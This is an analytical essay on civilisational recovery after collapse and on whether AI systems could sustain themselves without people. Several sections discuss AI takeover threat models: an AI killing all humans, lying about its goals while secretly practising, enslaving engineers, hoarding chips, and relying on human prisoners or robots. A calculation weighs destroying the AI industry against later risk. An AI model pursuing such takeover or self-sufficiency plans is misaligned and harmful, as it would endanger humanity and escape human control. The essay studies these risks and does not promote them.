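| Rodriguez, best case | Hunting and gathering | Industry | 100–3,700 years |
| Rodriguez, pessimistic case | Hunting and gathering | Industry | 1,000–33,000 years |
| Jehn | Hunting and gathering | Modern developed country | 3,400–8,500 years |
| Ladish | Various collapses | Full recovery | Decades to about 200 years |
| MacAskill | 99.9% of people dead | Today's technology | Well over 95% likely, no date |

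Much of the gap between estimates comes from different assumptions about how much the old civilisation would help survivors. Jehn bases his 5,000 years on the pace of societies that had to invent everything themselves. If survivors progressed 3 to 90 times faster than those societies, as Rodriguez assumes, Jehn's estimate would fall to between about 60 and 1,700 years.

Some readers thought even she had underestimated this help. One suggested that survivors could reach the level of ancient Athens in at most 100 years and industrialise in another 100. This reader argued that inventing each technology, rather than building it, had taken so long the first time, and that rulers who knew cannons and aeroplanes were possible would pay for the work. In reply to a similar argument, another reader said that the most accessible fuel and minerals were gone.

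The starting point also makes a large difference, and hunting and gathering seems too pessimistic for most global collapses. If 99% of people died at random, 10 to 20 million subsistence farmers would survive, and they would have little reason to stop farming unless the climate forced them to. Survivors could then skip Jehn's first stage and probably most of the second. The 500 years he allows for the rest would also be too long if survivors had good books and working examples to copy.

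Survivors would probably have books. Rodriguez counts 2.6 million libraries worldwide, about 80,000 of them in countries that have very dry regions and would probably stay out of a nuclear war. After the Second World War, Harvard's president privately asked the university librarian about microfilming the most important books and burying the copies around the country. The librarian planned for 500,000 volumes, but they dropped the idea, partly because they thought libraries in university towns would probably survive anyway.

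People can lose a skill even when examples of it are all around them. Europeans mostly stopped building in concrete for well over a thousand years, although Roman concrete buildings were still standing. Small populations are especially vulnerable, because few students become better than their teachers. Books reduce this danger, but the astrobiologist Lewis Dartnell, who wrote a guide to rebuilding civilisation, points out in an interview with the careers charity 80,000 Hours that most of them describe how people do things now. A survivor would need to know which simpler machine to build first.

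The optimistic estimates are also not fully independent, so their agreement is weaker evidence than four separate studies would be. Dartnell supervised Rodriguez's research, MacAskill advised on it, and both Dartnell and Rodriguez contributed to MacAskill's book. Haydn Belfield also discussed the research with Rodriguez, and he reached a similar conclusion in a book chapter that he summarised in a comment on Happier World's *What If 99% of Humanity Vanished?*.

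Based on these estimates, one to five centuries seems to me a reasonable guess for how long industry would take to return after a global collapse that left farming and many libraries intact. Thousands of years would be more plausible if survivors lost both.

### Whether a second industrial revolution would have enough fuel

Britain industrialised with coal that miners could reach easily, and people have since burned much of the world's most accessible fuel. In a 2015 essay, Dartnell asked whether a society could industrialise without any fossil fuels. The Long Now Foundation quotes his answer as "maybe – but it would be extremely difficult".

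Survivors could produce electricity more easily than industrial heat, because they could attach generators to windmills and waterwheels. Iron, steel, brick, cement and glass all need very high temperatures, as Dartnell explains in the extract in Isegoria's *Can civilisation reboot without fossil fuels?* (2015), and it is difficult to match a blast furnace by concentrating sunlight with mirrors. Survivors also couldn't start with solar panels, because making them requires highly purified silicon and therefore an advanced industry.

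Cheap coal also made it worthwhile to experiment with early steam engines, which wasted most of their fuel. Subrealism's *your species cannot reboot its civilizational OS without fossil fuels* (2016) quotes another passage from the essay, which asks whether anyone would have tested these engines without readily mined coal, and whether engineers could have gone straight to the more complicated internal combustion engine.

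#### Remaining coal

The simplest reply is that plenty of accessible coal remains. Dartnell agrees, and told 80,000 Hours that his essay deliberately imagined a world without accessible coal, perhaps one or two centuries from now. Oil is a bigger problem because most of what remains is hard to reach.

What We Owe The Future estimates that surface coal reserves held about 7,800 exajoules of energy in 2010, slightly more than the 7,400 or so that the world got from all fossil fuels between 1800 and 1980. Even if surface mines had removed 100 exajoules a year since 2010, about 6,200 would remain, equal to most of the fossil energy used in that period. A single American mine, North Antelope Rochelle, holds about 24 exajoules, more than half of what the world got from fossil fuels between 1800 and 1850.

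Not all survivors could use this coal. Much of it is in a few large countries, and modern surface mines depend on enormous diesel and electric machines. People with shovels could start with seams that these machines had already uncovered, but the work would be slow, and abandoned pits might have flooded. Communities far from any mine would need ships or railways to get coal.

#### Charcoal, water power and scrap

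Charcoal can replace coal in a furnace, and Brazil makes a large share of its steel with it. Growing the wood today takes land that people need for food, but after a global collapse most farmland would be abandoned. Dartnell expects forest to cover it again within a decade or two.

The amount of land needed to make charcoal for iron looks manageable. If a hectare of forest can supply enough charcoal to smelt roughly one tonne of iron a year, 80 million people each using 100 kilograms of new iron a year would need 80,000 square kilometres of forest, about the area of Austria. Wood would become scarcer and more expensive as the population grew, as it did in Elizabethan England, but by then survivors might have the machines to mine coal.

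Water and wind could supply much of the rest. Rodriguez cites a traditional windmill that produced over 50,000 kilowatt-hours a year after researchers fitted it with a generator, more than the roughly 40,000 she gives for an average European's total energy use. Electricity can also provide high temperatures. Steelmakers already melt scrap in electric furnaces, and a surviving hydroelectric dam could power one.

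Scrap would also save much of the work of mining and smelting, because the iron in a ruined city has already been smelted. Dartnell says that even badly corroded metal would be a very rich ore. Survivors could also take tools and parts from abandoned workshops, including the precise metal screws needed to make accurate machines, which engineers originally took 200 to 300 years to develop. In the 1980s a machinist built an entire metalworking shop from clay, sand, charcoal and scrap.

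These replies make a permanent energy shortage unlikely after a single collapse, but expensive energy could still slow growth. One of Rodriguez's readers worried that output might then grow no faster than the population, leaving everyone too poor to invest in anything better. Knowledge would make this easier to avoid, because survivors with designs for an efficient engine could skip the wasteful early ones. Dartnell's argument is therefore most serious if people lose both the fuel and the designs, or if civilisation collapses several times and uses up more coal each time.

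### From steelworks to leading-edge chips

An industrial society might still be a long way from building AI. Rodriguez's calculation ends with industrialisation, although she refers to current technology in her summary. One reader took "recovery" to mean roughly the technology of 1945, before anyone had made a transistor.

It first took about 250 years to get from early factories to large language models. A second attempt could be much faster if engineers had the old textbooks. The earlier estimate for the southern countries was 42 years to 7-nanometre chips, but those countries would start with working universities and power grids. A society that had just rebuilt its first steelworks might need 50 to 150 years, though this is a guess.

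It would also need enough people, perhaps the 50 million or so it would take to pay for a leading-edge fab. A collapse that killed 99% would leave more than that, but they would be poor and scattered. After higher death tolls, the population would first have to grow. If it starts at *P* and grows by a fraction *g* each year, it reaches 50 million after

ln(50 million / P) / ln(1 + g) years.

| Survivors | At 1% growth a year | At 2% growth a year |
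|---|---|---|
| 8 million (99.9% dead) | 184 years | 93 years |
| 800,000 (99.99% dead) | 416 years | 209 years |

Both rates are far above the average population growth of about 0.04% a year between 10,000 BC and 1700, but hygiene and basic medicine make them possible. People could rebuild simpler industries while the population grew, so the time needed for regrowth would overlap with the other delays. Even so, if 99.99% of people died, it seems very unlikely that the survivors and their descendants would regain the technology of the 2020s within a century.

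### Rebuilding with outside help

Some ruined countries have recovered far faster than any of this. West German industry passed its 1936 output by about 1950, and Japanese output per person returned to its pre-war level by the mid-1950s. Hiroshima had an estimated 255,000 to 343,000 inhabitants before the atomic bomb and 357,000 by 1955. Davis and Weinstein, cited in What We Owe The Future, found that bombed Japanese cities typically recovered their population, their share of manufacturing and even the particular industries they had before.

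Ladish uses the postwar recoveries of Germany and Japan to argue that a state's ability to plan and coordinate may matter more than how many people survive. A reader objected that Germany had lost only about 10% of its people and Japan about 5%. Both countries also received American aid and could buy food and machines abroad and sell their own goods there. Much of Germany's factory equipment had survived the bombing. These recoveries show how quickly skilled people can rebuild with outside help, but not which of these advantages were essential.

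After a regional loss, the chip industry would still have most of the advantages that helped countries rebuild after wars. If East Asian chipmaking disappeared, American and European firms could supply equipment and train staff, and customers everywhere would pay for new fabs. The post-war recoveries therefore suggest that rebuilding would take years rather than generations, although no country then had to replace anything as specialised as an EUV machine.

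The precedents fit a hemispheric loss less closely. Southern countries would still have governments, schools and working industries, and could trade with one another and help survivors in the north. But no economy like that of the United States in 1945 would remain to supply the most advanced machines. China's more recent growth shows the value of such suppliers. Technology that other countries had already developed helped China reduce the share of its workers in farming from about 80% to 25% in 50 years. Southern countries would inherit much of that knowledge but would have to make more of the equipment themselves, so several decades seem more realistic than the roughly ten years that Germany and Japan needed.

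A global collapse would leave no outside country to send food, machines or teachers. The Black Death is a closer precedent for the share of people killed. It killed somewhere between 23% and 60% of Europe's people, and European civilisation survived. But even the higher estimate is far below 99%, and most survivors already knew how to farm and did not depend on a power grid.

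## Whether AI systems could rebuild without people

Some AI systems might still be running after a global collapse. They don't need food, and a single model may contain more information about metallurgy, medicine and chip design than any surviving person knows. But they depend on people for nearly all physical work, and to rebuild industry they would have to take over that work before their computers failed.

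### Why killing everyone could doom an AI

AI Impacts, the research group that estimated how long GPUs last, argues that an AI that killed all humans would probably destroy itself too. It was replying to Yudkowsky, who wrote in 2022 that losing to a powerful enough AI would look at least as deadly as everyone on Earth dropping dead in the same second. AI Impacts reasons that with no people left, nobody would run the power stations or replace broken parts. The AI's chips would wear out within years, and the engineers who knew how to make more would be dead.

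An AI might work out how to do all this on its own, but AI Impacts replies that it couldn't be confident without trying, so its future would depend on untested skills. It could practise first, but people would notice an AI running its own chip factory much more easily than one lying about its goals. It could enslave or persuade the engineers, but it would need the cooperation of a great many people in many countries. Finally, it might not care whether it survived. AI Impacts accepts this, but says an AI without long-term goals would also have less reason to kill everyone.

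One commenter complained that AI Impacts never considers how an AI that wanted to solve these problems would approach them, and so misses obvious partial solutions. The complaint seems fair. An AI could hoard spare chips, run them cool to make them last, or wait until companies had automated more of their factories. Another commenter thought that any AI able to kill everyone at once would have foreseen the problem. A less capable AI might not foresee it. A third commenter imagined an AI that seizes data centres and power stations without planning ahead, wrecks society, and then can't find anyone to make repairs.

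The reply about practising in secret also looks weaker if Cotra is right that AI companies, fabs and equipment makers will race to automate their own work because it would be faster and cheaper. AI systems would then get the practice openly, funded by their owners.

AI Impacts' argument is mainly about whether a careful AI would choose to kill everyone. The AI would face the same problems if a war or a disease killed everyone instead.

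### What a self-sufficient AI has to do

Cotra set out her definition in Planned Obsolescence in January 2026. A self-sufficient AI population is a set of AI systems together with the physical infrastructure they need: their chips, the industry that makes and powers the chips, and the robots that build and maintain that industry. If every human suddenly dropped dead, the AIs "could keep making more copies of themselves indefinitely". That would involve at least five kinds of work:

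- **Repair:** maintaining and eventually replacing buildings, power equipment, computers and robots.
- **Power:** running the existing power stations and building new ones.
- **Mining:** digging up raw materials such as high-purity quartz, and finding alternatives when a deposit runs out.
- **Chipmaking:** turning quartz into wafers and wafers into chips, then building data centres to hold them.
- **Robot building:** making the machines that do everything else.

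At first the AIs could multiply without building anything, by training smaller versions of themselves so that more copies fit on the same chips. The gains from this would eventually run out. Over longer periods the AIs would also have to cope with pollution from their own industry and with rare disasters such as geomagnetic storms.

An AI could be clever enough for all of this and still fail Cotra's test because nobody had given it the robots. If people were still maintaining the power stations when they died, the AI might not be able to deploy robots quickly enough to keep the grid running. Cotra doubts that AI would have the ability but lack the robots for more than a couple of years, because she expects companies to install the technology soon after it works.

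The word "indefinitely" makes this a strict standard. An AI that ran on scavenged chips for 40 years and then stopped would not be self-sufficient, but human survivors might still have to deal with it for most of their lives.

### Ten years or fifty

In their 2026 debate in the magazine Asterisk, Cotra and Lee differed by decades on when a self-sufficient AI population might exist. Cotra thinks one might exist within five years and is more likely than not to exist within ten. Lee thinks the chance is less than 10% within 20 years. His median is 50 years, and he thinks there is a 10–20% chance that it never happens.

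Part of the disagreement is about robots' hands. A human hand is full of touch sensors and can apply exactly the right force, and Lee thinks today's robots are far from matching it. Picking up a fragile object is harder for a robot than dancing. Cotra suspects that robots are limited mainly by the AI models that control them, and that a better model could do far more with the same body. Lee concedes that robots with crude hands could do most jobs if people redesigned the world's machines, for instance with bigger knobs. But such redesigns would be little help right after a catastrophe, when robots would have to use the machines people left behind.

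Lee puts at least as much weight on repair. A human body can work for decades and heals many of its own injuries. Lee imagines a robot that goes back to the factory after a week because a motor in its elbow has worn out. This would be expensive today and could be fatal to an AI on its own, because robots would have to do the repairs. A population of robots can grow only if

L > M + B

where *L* is the number of hours a robot works in its lifetime, *M* is the robot labour needed to keep it going, and *B* is the robot labour needed to build its replacement, including a share of the mining, power and parts. Suppose a robot works 20 hours a day and breaks down every week, so that it does 140 hours of work between repairs. If a repair would take a person 20 hours and robots are three times slower, it uses up 60 of those hours. If robots are ten times slower, it takes 200, and the robots break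 down faster than they can fix one another.

Lee and Cotra are closer on how fast robot production could grow. Lee expects it to take 10 to 20 years to get from a good prototype to between 100 million and a billion cheap, repairable robots. Cotra assumes that companies now make around 10,000 humanoid robots a year. If that doubled every year, the total would pass one million in about seven years, 100 million in 13 and a billion in 17, which is close to Lee's range. But Cotra thinks today's humanoids may already be the start of this growth, while Lee thinks a robot worth mass-producing doesn't exist yet. He points to the delivery company Starship, whose sidewalk robots seemed to work well six years earlier but still aren't everywhere.

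Cotra thinks a superintelligent AI might direct laboratory work that leads to tiny, partly biological, self-replicating machines, which could do the work instead of robots. Lee doesn't rule this out. He compares the human body to a bird. People can build aircraft that outperform birds in some ways, but nobody can build a machine that flies as efficiently as a bird and lands on a branch. Matching the body's ability to repair itself might take a different kind of technology and decades of research. Current robot tests can't settle whether the biological route would work, but anyone who takes it seriously has a reason to expect AI systems to become self-sufficient earlier than robot factories alone would suggest.

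They also disagree about whether AI would have the unwritten skills of chip engineers, the problem behind Lee's story of the vanished industry.

### Using people as hands

An AI would need far fewer robots if people did the difficult physical work. Cotra describes a weaker milestone in which unskilled workers wear cameras and earpieces and an AI tells them what to do. Lee thinks this could be possible a decade or more before robots can do everything at a reasonable cost, although he hopes people wouldn't put up with it.

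Cotra finds it plausible that a few thousand people would be enough, as long as there were also millions of robots. Lee thinks it would take tens of millions of people, because the jobs robots can't do are scattered around the world. If a mine in Chile produces something the AI needs, somebody has to be at that mine when a robot gets stuck. Other people have to climb telephone poles and crawl under floors to connect cables.

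The number of people needed depends heavily on the share of work that robots can do. Suppose 50 million people keep today's AI systems going, which is in line with Cotra's guess. If robots took over 95% of the work, 2.5 million people would still be needed. At 99%, the number would be 500,000, and at 99.99% it would be 5,000. Cotra's figure of a few thousand therefore requires almost complete automation. Lee's figure of tens of millions may be too high, since he has a whole modern economy in mind. An AI would have to feed its workers, but it wouldn't need to keep making cars and clothes for billions of people.

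After a global collapse, tens of millions of workers would be a large share of the people alive, most of whom would be busy growing food. Half a million would be easier to find, but an AI would still have to bring them together from all over the world. After a hemispheric loss, Australia, Brazil and South Africa alone would have 300 million people, and many might work for an AI willingly if it helped them restore their own industry.

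Cotra is more worried about an AI that needs only thousands or hundreds of people, because a few willing helpers or prisoners might be enough to keep it running after everyone else had died. One commenter on AI Impacts' argument expected the easiest way for AI to become self-sufficient to involve keeping some people around, possibly for several generations.

### The first weeks without a power grid

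In the same forum debate where Steven Byrnes proposed making chips with electron beams, he and another commenter argued about a harder case, in which everyone dies at once. The other commenter thought a lack of electricity would stop the AI almost immediately. Grids would fail within days and generators would break down within weeks or months, so the AI could not build anything, however clever it was. The commenter's only evidence was a couple of Reddit comments, but a quick collapse is plausible because grids need constant supervision.

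Byrnes had a much smaller system in mind, a single AI as capable as the mathematician John von Neumann, running on a chip with its own solar panel and controlling two robots. Each chip and panel the robots scavenged would support another copy of the AI. Solar panels can work for 30 years, and Byrnes thought chips could last for decades if the AI kept them cool and free of dust. Many home solar systems shut down when the grid does, but he expected a resourceful engineer to get around this with car batteries and some wiring. The other commenter, who had missed the separate solar panels, then agreed that such an AI could rebuild, though slowly and painfully.

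Such a small start would need little electricity. The pair of desktop computers that can run Meta's open-weight model needs about 15 solar panels. If each robot draws 250 watts for 20 hours a day, two robots need about seven more, so all the panels would fit on the roof of a large building. A 100-kilowatt cabinet of data-centre chips would need about 1,600 panels, a small solar farm. Losing the grid would therefore stop most copies of an AI, but perhaps not all. An attack on infrastructure could then hurt people more than the AI, as Vermeer fears.

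Byrnes assumed a much more capable AI than anyone can run on two desktop computers today, with the robots and solar panels already connected to it. No frontier model is known to have this setup. If everyone died tomorrow, today's AI systems would very probably shut down within days or weeks and stay off.

A future AI that survived those weeks would have decades before it ran out of chips. With everyone dead, it could in principle collect all of the roughly 20 million accelerators shipped by late 2025. If 9% failed each year, about 180,000 would still work after 50 years. Robots would be much scarcer. At the production rates Cotra mentions, there are probably hundreds of accelerators for every humanoid, and unlike chips, robots have motors and joints that wear out.

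The AI might also use other kinds of robot. In July, Google DeepMind (2026) introduced a model that runs on a robot's own computer and can adapt to a completely new robot body with a few hours of data. Amazon alone has deployed more than a million warehouse robots, although most can do very little on their own.

The robots could start slowly as long as their numbers kept growing. Two robots would become a million in about 19 years if the population doubled every year, or in 57 years if it doubled every three. In either case, some of the old chips would still work by then. If each robot wore out before it could help make another, the population would eventually fall to zero, and starting with more robots would only delay this.

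### What robots could do in 2026

Language models became much better at controlling robots during 2026. *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, July 2026) tested models that had to move a robot's joints without help from a pre-trained controller. None could get a humanoid up from the floor, even in simulation, and the best model completed only 5.5% of its tasks with a simulated robot arm in a kitchen. The models were also far too slow for the legged robots, which needed about 83 commands a second. A model could give one every few seconds, so the researchers paused the simulation to let it keep up.

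In November, Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) gave models control of a simulated humanoid for ten household and factory tasks. Each model practised each task five times, then attempted it in ten new scenes with only the notes and code it had kept from practice. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts, ahead of 43 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. Astra succeeded every time at fitting a part onto a cart on a conveyor, and every model tested could walk the robot to its goal. But across 90 attempts to load a dishwasher, the models got only five dishes into the rack, and none got any laundry into the washing machine. Four months earlier, even standing up had been too hard for models in another test, though the two tests are too different for an exact comparison.

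Progress on real robots has been fast too. The robotics company XDOF has models control two-armed robots in 16 tasks, each repeated 30 times. *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (量子位, 2026), from a Chinese technology outlet, reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded 19.6% of the time and that GPT-6.2 Astra reached 41.2% two months later. The newer model tied a knot in a rope and unfolded a T-shirt, which no model had managed in 143 earlier valid attempts. This supports Cotra's view that better models can get much more out of existing robots. *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Williams, 2026) describes an experiment that also supports it. An OpenAI employee had GPT-6 Astra paint a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge with a cheap robot arm, and the fifth version was very good.

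The evidence about touch is similar. The designer of a set of robot challenges, interviewed in Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, expected that turning a key in a lock would require force sensors. The company Physical Intelligence did it with cameras alone, after training on many human demonstrations. But Rivière and Denain's February 2026 survey, *Where Autonomy Works*, notes that the company's robots succeeded only about half the time across these challenges, and that nobody had shown the key robot opening a lock it hadn't trained on. An AI left to run the world's machines would constantly encounter unfamiliar ones.

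#### The Mercedes-Benz trial

The best-known factory result is for a robot-control model that turns camera images and instructions into movements. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) presents it as Google DeepMind's most capable yet. Gasgoo's *Google Upgrades Robot “Brain,” Mercedes-Benz Plant Tests Achieve 96% Success Rate* (2026) describes a trial on Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany, where a humanoid picked loose metal brackets out of bins and sorted them into containers. A second model kept track of the overall job.

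In other tests, according to 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026), the success rate rose from 0% to 93% for closing a toolbox lid, from 29% to 75% for taking down a hanging mug, and from 0% to 52% for sweeping rubbish into a dustpan.

A 96% success rate is impressive for a humanoid, but low for a factory with no people to help. If a job takes 20 consecutive actions, each succeeds 96% of the time and one failure spoils the job, only 44% of jobs succeed. Robots can often try again, for example after dropping a bracket, but not after breaking the only spare mirror for a lithography machine. 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) notes that Google DeepMind didn't disclose the number of trials, how long they took or how fast the line was moving.

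#### Hard tasks and long shifts

AI systems still fail at most of the hardest robot tasks. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that the best language model fully completes one in ten of the hardest tasks in a test on real robots, and that each success takes about 30 minutes and $115 of computing. Playground calculates that if progress continues as fast as it has since September, the best model will complete nine in ten within a year, at three minutes and $12 each. At the average pace of the past two years, it would complete only about a quarter. Playground sells robot evaluations, and three months is a short period to extrapolate from, but even the slower forecast would more than double the current success rate.

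Speed remains a problem because large models are slow to respond. *Robot-Use Agents*, an essay about connecting language models to robots, mentions both slow models and slow internet connections as causes of delay. An AI could avoid network delay by running on a computer next to the robots. It could also write a program for a routine movement once, and the robot could then repeat the movement without waiting for the model.

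The table compares Cotra's five kinds of work with the closest thing robots had done by late 2026.

| Work | Closest evidence | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Repair | Robots push rigid plugs into sockets, at 27 seconds each | Working inside a cramped machine |
| Power | A Google model reads gauges and liquid levels | Replacing a turbine bearing or a transformer |
| Mining | Thousands of trucks drive themselves around mines | Maintaining the trucks and clearing blockages |
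| Chipmaking | Fabs already automate much of the routine work | Dealing with unusual faults |
| Robot building | Robots sort brackets and fit single parts | Assembling many different parts with tools |

The examples of plugs and mine trucks come from Rivière and Denain, and Google announced the gauge-reading model. The comment on fabs is Lee's impression. Robots look weakest at repair and at building other robots. As of February, no robot had attempted to connect the cables inside a desktop computer, which is probably easier than replacing the motor in another robot's elbow. In the closest attempt at building flat-pack furniture, a robot held the planks while a person put in all the screws. Models have improved since then, but none of the later tests involved repairing a robot.

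None of them measured how long robots can work without people, either. In one of the longest runs that Rivière and Denain describe, a robot folded more than 850 napkins in 24 hours with no human help. The best four-legged robots need recharging after about two hours. An AI without people would need its robots to maintain one another for decades, in buildings that were slowly falling apart.

The results from late 2026 therefore favour Cotra on the intelligence needed to control a robot, but barely address Lee's doubts about durability and repair. Both said they would watch robot production over the next few years, and Lee would also watch cost and repairability. Lee's estimate of a less than 10% chance within 20 years looks too low if models keep improving at close to this pace, but Cotra's ten-year timeline would also require progress in hardware that these tests don't show.

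### AI as an adviser to survivors

These problems with robots matter much less if people survive and want the AI's help. Survivors would have good hands and bodies that heal, but most would know little about power stations or steelmaking. A saved model contains some information about nearly every trade. The cameras and earpieces that Cotra imagines for an AI's workforce could also let an AI help a farmer repair a pump, with the farmer in charge.

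An adviser would be most valuable where a whole speciality had died out. In the earlier example of a pandemic, chipmaking depended on 50 specialities with ten experts each. If 90% of people died at random, the chance that any one speciality lost all its experts would be

0.9¹⁰ ≈ 35%

so survivors would lose about 17 of the 50, and an AI would have to stand in only for those. The surviving experts could teach it what they knew and check its advice in neighbouring fields.

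How useful a surviving model would be depends on its training. Today's models are trained on many textbooks and manuals, which should be enough for them to guide someone through a blood transfusion or the wiring of a generator. Their training data contains much less of what chip engineers know but never wrote down. Cotra expects companies to train models on that knowledge too, but a chipmaker would probably keep such a model on its own computers, so there would be far fewer copies of it than of an open-weight model.

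An AI could also help with the problem Dartnell raised, which is that books mostly describe how people do things now. A survivor could tell the AI what tools, metals and fuel were available and ask which machine to build first. If the first attempt failed, the survivor could show it a photograph, and it could suggest what had gone wrong.

An AI model's advice would sometimes be wrong, and a wrong answer can sound as confident as a right one. Survivors could test a new fertiliser on one corner of a field, but they might have only one chance to restart a damaged turbine. If an AI had caused the catastrophe, they would also have to consider whether the model was deliberately misleading them. Older models saved before the disaster might be easier to trust, and survivors could compare answers from several companies' models.

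The adviser's computer might also fail long before industry returned. The survivors could prepare for that by having the adviser write down its advice. At full speed, the pair of desktop computers described earlier could produce about 20 books' worth of text a day. With a working printer and enough paper, a village could have a technical library within a year, written for the tools and materials it had, and people could still read it after all the computers had failed.

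## Whether a second attempt at AI would be safer

If survivors rebuild advanced AI, they will face the same problem of making it safe. Destroying the first generation of AI lowers the long-run danger only if a second attempt never happens or goes better than the first would have.

### Sisyphus risk

MacAskill considers a closely related case, in which humanity builds superintelligence safely but then loses it in a disaster. He calls the disaster a catastrophic setback if it returns civilisation to a level of technology it had at least 100 years earlier. Later generations would have to develop advanced AI again, and might not do so safely. He calls this added danger Sisyphus risk, after the king in Greek myth who had to push the same boulder uphill for ever.

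The danger he has in mind is existential risk, the chance that humanity dies out or permanently loses most of its potential for a good future. Let *p* be the existential risk of the first attempt, *q* the chance of a setback if that attempt succeeds, and *p*₂ the existential risk of the second attempt. The total is

p + (1 − p) × q × p₂

The second term is the Sisyphus risk. MacAskill first uses the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of about 17% for all existential risks this century. If both attempts carry that risk and the chance of a setback is 10%, the Sisyphus risk is 1.4 percentage points.

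The risk from a second attempt makes a bigger difference to estimates of the danger from nuclear war. Ord puts the existential risk from nuclear war this century at about 0.1%. MacAskill supposes that there is a 5% chance of a nuclear war that causes a setback after humanity has built superintelligence, and that the second attempt then carries a 10% risk. That adds 5% × 10%, or 0.5 percentage points, which raises the existential risk from nuclear war to about 0.6%, six times Ord's estimate. MacAskill doesn't multiply by (1 − *p*), the chance that the first attempt succeeds. This is correct only if the 5% already allows for the chance that the first attempt fails. If it doesn't, and *p* is 17%, the war adds about 0.4 points.

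Civilisation could also suffer several setbacks. Suppose every attempt has the same *p* and *q*. A setback then returns civilisation to where it started, so the eventual chance of an existential catastrophe, *E*, satisfies E = p + (1 − p) × q × E. Solving for *E* gives

E = p / (1 − (1 − p)q)

If *p* is 10%, *E* is 11% when *q* is 10%, 18% when *q* is 50%, and 53% when *q* is 90%. Setbacks have to be very likely before they dominate *E*. When *p* and *q* are both 10%, lowering *p* by one percentage point reduces *E* ten times as much as lowering *q* by the same amount.

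One reader thought even 10% was too high for *q*, because AI systems and robots can't catch a disease and don't need farms, so a pandemic might kill most people without setting technology back. But MacAskill expects a dangerous period of perhaps decades when rival powers control superintelligence and AI may make weapons cheaper before it protects anyone from them. The reader's point also depends on robots that can keep industry running, which don't exist yet, and it applies less to a nuclear war that destroys data centres.

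### A test for destruction

In MacAskill's formula the setback comes after humanity has succeeded, so it can only add risk. Someone who wants to destroy the AI industry would act before the first attempt, and would be exchanging one risk for another. Let *d* be the chance that the destruction itself ends humanity, and *r* the chance that somebody later rebuilds advanced AI. Destruction lowers existential risk only if

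d + (1 − d) × r × p₂ < p

Geoffrey Hinton, one of the most cited AI scientists, has given two very different values for *p*. MIRI quotes him as calling 10% a reasonable number for the chance that AI will wipe out humanity within 20 years, and as saying in April 2024 that the risk was more than 50%. Suppose *d* is 1% and *r* is 95%, which is close to MacAskill's odds of recovery.

**A case that passes.** If *p* is 50% and a more careful second attempt would carry a risk of 30%, the risk after destruction is

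0.01 + 0.99 × 0.95 × 0.30 ≈ 29%

**A case that fails.** If *p* is 10% and the second attempt would be just as risky, the risk after destruction is

0.01 + 0.99 × 0.95 × 0.10 ≈ 10.4%

In the second case, *p*₂ would have to be below about 9.6% for destruction to help at all.

The test treats the 5% chance that nobody rebuilds as a safe outcome, which is generous. If nobody rebuilds because industry never returns, humanity may have lost most of its potential, which is also an existential catastrophe. Counting the whole 5% as failure raises the first result to 34%, which still passes. But destruction could then pass only if the second attempt was safer than the first.

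The value of *d* also has to account for what could happen during the long wait. Nick Beckstead points out in *The long-term significance of reducing global catastrophic risks* (GiveWell, 2015) that a stalled civilisation could still use the weapons it had already invented. Another war or an engineered disease might kill the survivors of the first catastrophe.

Above all, the formula leaves out the billions of deaths. If the destruction killed half of humanity, even the first case would fail the earlier test, which counts only people alive today. Only someone who gives great weight to future generations could call it a success.

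### How much safety research would survive

The test depends mostly on *p*₂, and one reason to expect it to be high is that survivors might have lost what researchers know about alignment. Most of that research exists only as computer files, which decay without maintenance. MacAskill adds that few people understand it. Many people know how to farm or improvise a power supply, but a collapse that killed 90–99% of humanity would kill most alignment researchers and leave the rest struggling to stay alive. He thinks that without special preparation, a later society would be very unlikely to recover even the broad techniques.

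That seems too pessimistic for anything short of a global collapse. If only the Northern Hemisphere collapsed, people in Australia or Brazil could copy the papers they already had, and could probably use a saved language model to understand many of them. They would lose more of what the leading companies never published, including which training tricks worked and which experiments failed.

A later society could also rediscover lost alignment methods. One of MacAskill's readers argued that some of today's methods, such as those that use reinforcement learning, closely resemble the methods that make AI capable, so anyone who could build a powerful model would probably know how to build a fairly well-behaved one. This is reassuring only if such methods also work on superintelligence, which the reader acknowledged is uncertain.

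Another reader thought the total amount of lost knowledge mattered less than which knowledge was lost. The worst outcome would be for survivors to keep everything they needed to build powerful AI and lose everything they needed to control it. This is a realistic danger, because the basic training methods fit in a small book and there may be a million copies of open-weight models. But the same reader wondered whether keeping the knowledge of how to build AI might be good, since it would let researchers test safety methods on real systems.

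If the catastrophe destroyed only the Northern Hemisphere, the southern countries might have a long time to do alignment research. They could run today's models for decades before they had the chips to train much stronger ones. The models they studied would be useful but probably unable to take over the world, and no competitor would be releasing a better one every few months. This may be the best case for a safer second attempt, though it assumes that a society short of spare parts and trained engineers would pay people to do this research.

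Before any catastrophe, people could cheaply improve the odds that a second attempt would be safer. A reader asked whether someone should print AI safety papers and store them safely. MacAskill replied that this might be very valuable for its cost, and suggested using acid-free paper, microfilm or etched metal. Another participant in the discussion had already put together a downloadable archive, but hadn't updated it for a couple of years.

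### Whether survivors would be more careful

A later civilisation would learn early on that its predecessors had built something like AGI. Matt Putz, a visiting scholar at the research group Forethought, thinks this would transform the politics of AI and plausibly make the risks easier to manage. He expects people to work hard at recovering old records, partly out of curiosity and partly because knowing which technologies had paid off would make investors rich. But those records could also lead companies to invest in deep learning much sooner, which might leave less time to prepare.

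People disagree about how much caution a disaster teaches. In the GiveWell post, Beckstead argues that people learn narrow lessons. People still cite the 1918 influenza pandemic when arguing for preparing for new diseases, but it did little to prepare anyone for nuclear weapons. One commenter, Sören Mindermann, replied that a catastrophe caused by a failure of cooperation might teach people to cooperate better in general. Beckstead doubted this because wars caused by such failures don't seem to have helped countries cooperate on climate change.

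Survivors may learn even the narrow lessons poorly. In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better*, MacAskill writes that the world is not much better prepared for a pandemic than it was before COVID-19, and is in some ways worse off, because pandemics have become more political and people seem to trust vaccines less. When he made a similar point about the 1918 flu pandemic, a reader replied that earlier pandemics had improved the response to COVID-19, citing the rapid development of vaccines.

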